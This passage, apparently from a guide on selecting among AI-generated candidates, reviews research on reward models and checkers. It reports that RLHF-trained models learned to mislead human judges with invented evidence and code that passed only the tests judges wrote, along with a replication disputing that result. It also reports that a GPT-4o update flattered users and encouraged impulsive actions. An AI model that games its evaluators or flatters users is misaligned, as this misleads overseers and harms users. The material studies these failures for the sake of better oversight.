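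Individual experts agreed with the majority of their group 75 per cent of the time, but five people tossing coins would agree with their own majority 69 per cent of the time. Mathematical complexity also seems to have misled the experts, since they often chose the more complex idea in pairs where it had done worse, which is a sign of choosing for something other than quality.

A version of GPT-4.1 trained on 6,000 earlier pairs, with a tool for finding related papers, was right on 29 of the 45 pairs, or 64 per cent. By the sample-size formula, detecting a chooser this good takes about 92 pairs, so the 45 pairs alone are weak evidence that it does better than chance. The full test of 1,585 pairs, on which the system was right 77 per cent of the time, is much stronger evidence. The system was also right 64 per cent of the time on unpublished ideas from the execution study. Models without this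 training did about as well as chance, even with the same tool, although a forecast counted as correct only if it stayed the same when the two ideas swapped order. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) applies similar training to much smaller models, using results from public leaderboards.

These results favour training a chooser on past outcomes over relying on expert opinion, at least where there are thousands of outcomes to learn from.

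### When training makes errors more convincing

The operator's tests of the chooser have so far used fixed candidates. Training on the choices changes the candidates, possibly in ways that make the chooser err more often. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with reading questions and programming problems whose right answers they knew. They trained 7-billion-parameter models by reinforcement learning, then had people judge outputs from before and after training. Judges had three minutes to check a reading answer, with the story available, and ten minutes to check a program, which they could run. They earned more for correct verdicts.

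For reading, the team used two reward models, one trained on judgements of similar answers and one on general user preferences. For programming, the reward was for passing the two easiest tests, which resembled the simple tests people tended to write.

| | Reading, specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval, percentage points | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
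| Wrong outputs that people approved, before and after | 41%, then 65% | 47%, then 70% | 30%, then 48% |
| Wrong verdicts, before and after | 43%, then 59% | 41%, then 48% | 31%, then 46% |

Correctness hardly changed. The trained reading model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The programming model wrote tangled code that passed the few tests its judges wrote, even when it failed more of the full test set than the old model's code. Judges spent slightly longer on the new programs and still made more mistakes. The paper warns that developers who spot-check a few outputs could be fooled the same way.

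*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a partial replication by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, has since weakened the case that ordinary training does this. They examined the original code and found that the reading model was given only the beginning of each story, and the reward models were given none of it. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86 to 88 per cent of the questions were impossible to answer from what the reading model had. Training could therefore teach it little except how to sound convincing, because it could not learn to answer correctly and the reward models could not recognise a correct answer.

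With the full stories, a newer model and some smaller changes, training raised accuracy from 49 to 72 per cent, and the reward rose with it. When the team kept the new model but cut the stories again, accuracy stayed near chance but did not fall. Chandna and colleagues reran only the version with the general reward and did not repeat the part with human judges. They found that about a third of the problem descriptions in the programming task had also lost their endings, but they did not retrain that model.

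The original team replied that they left out information deliberately, because real judges can't always read a long source. The paper doesn't mention this, but the point has some merit. The measurements of human error are still valid, but they describe what can happen when the chooser behind the reward can't check the answers against the source, and are poor evidence about training in which the chooser can. The practical lesson for operators is to check exactly what text the generator and the chooser receive, since a setting that cuts off long documents can destroy the selection signal without an error message.

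### User ratings and flattery

A clearer case is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which OpenAI finished releasing on 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Both are the company's own explanations, and it described the longer one as an early assessment.

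The update did well on standard evaluations, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but none of the evaluations required for release measured flattery. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

The user trial could not have caught this fault reliably, because it relied partly on the same kind of thumbs-up ratings as the new reward. If training pushes a model towards whatever users rate highly, high ratings in a trial show that training worked but are little evidence that the ratings track users' interests. A test needs a measure that was not used in the selection. The closest thing to one here was the testers' unease, and OpenAI has since said it will block releases on such grounds even when the numbers look good.

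### Why an audit can lose value as the generator improves

A test that worked last year can also become misleading because the candidates have improved. This happened with the format checker for maths answers that Cieślak and Łubiński studied. Its audit score was the chance that it would rate a successful answer above a failed one. If q is the share of failures with the right format, then

audit score = (1 − q) × (score against badly formatted failures) + q × (score against well-formatted failures).

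Before training, q was 0.16 and the two scores on the right were 0.997 and 0.507, which gives an audit score of 0.92. After training, q was 0.96 and the scores were 0.995 and 0.489, which gives 0.51. The audit score fell because the generator had almost stopped making the mistakes the checker was meant to catch, while the checker itself had barely changed. Even a perfect format checker can't rank two well-formatted answers, so its audit score after training would be 1 − q/2, or 0.52.

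An operator who used this audit to choose between checkers could pick the wrong one. In an engine-design task, the audit scored an imperfect feasibility checker higher (0.532) than a perfect one (0.515), because the imperfect one also happened to respond slightly to another requirement.

Retraining the checker on fresh candidates can make it worse, even though it seems the natural response to a falling score. Cieślak and Łubiński tried it with designs for processing heart recordings, where each design had to stay within limits on time and memory. The original checkers separated acceptable designs from unacceptable ones almost perfectly. After the checkers were retrained on whether each fresh design succeeded overall, their scores on older designs fell to about 0.9 for checkers that were small neural networks and 0.52 to 0.57 for those built from decision trees. When the retrained checkers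 were used to help choose among 16 designs, the chosen designs broke the limits 1 to 6 percentage points more often.

Using the correct labels for the limits was safer but still caused a large loss in one of four settings, because the fresh designs contained so few violations to learn from. Mixing older designs back into the training data prevented the damage in all four. The retraining experiment used small checkers on one engineering benchmark, and nobody has yet repeated it with a large language model as the checker.

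The remedy is to keep an archive of failures. Finding 50 badly formatted answers by labelling random failures takes about 60 labels when q is 0.16 and about 1,250 when it is 0.96. With an archive, the operator can test at any time whether the checker still catches the same kinds of failure, and can include them in any retraining. The archive can go out of date too, since a new generator may make an old mistake in a new way, so the operator also needs a fresh sample to test whether the current picks are good.

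| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Most sets contain nothing acceptable, and experts choosing from them do no better | No good candidates | Change the prompt, the model or its information. Draw more only if some sets do contain a good candidate |
| Picks win about half the time against random picks, and repeated choices often change | The chooser cannot see the difference | Give the chooser the source material, more time, an assistant or smaller tasks, or find a better-informed chooser |
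| Choices are consistent, but gold labels contradict them in one direction, such as towards flattery or length | The chooser prefers something other than quality | Rewrite the criteria, reduce the weight of that signal, and test with a measure that selection has not used |
| Quality was higher with fewer candidates or earlier in training, although scores have kept rising | Selection has gone too far | Lower n or return to the earlier model, then collect new choices on current outputs |
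| A checker's audit score falls as the generator improves, but it still catches archived failures | The mix of failures has changed | Keep the checker, audit it on its own kind of failure, and include those failures in any retraining |
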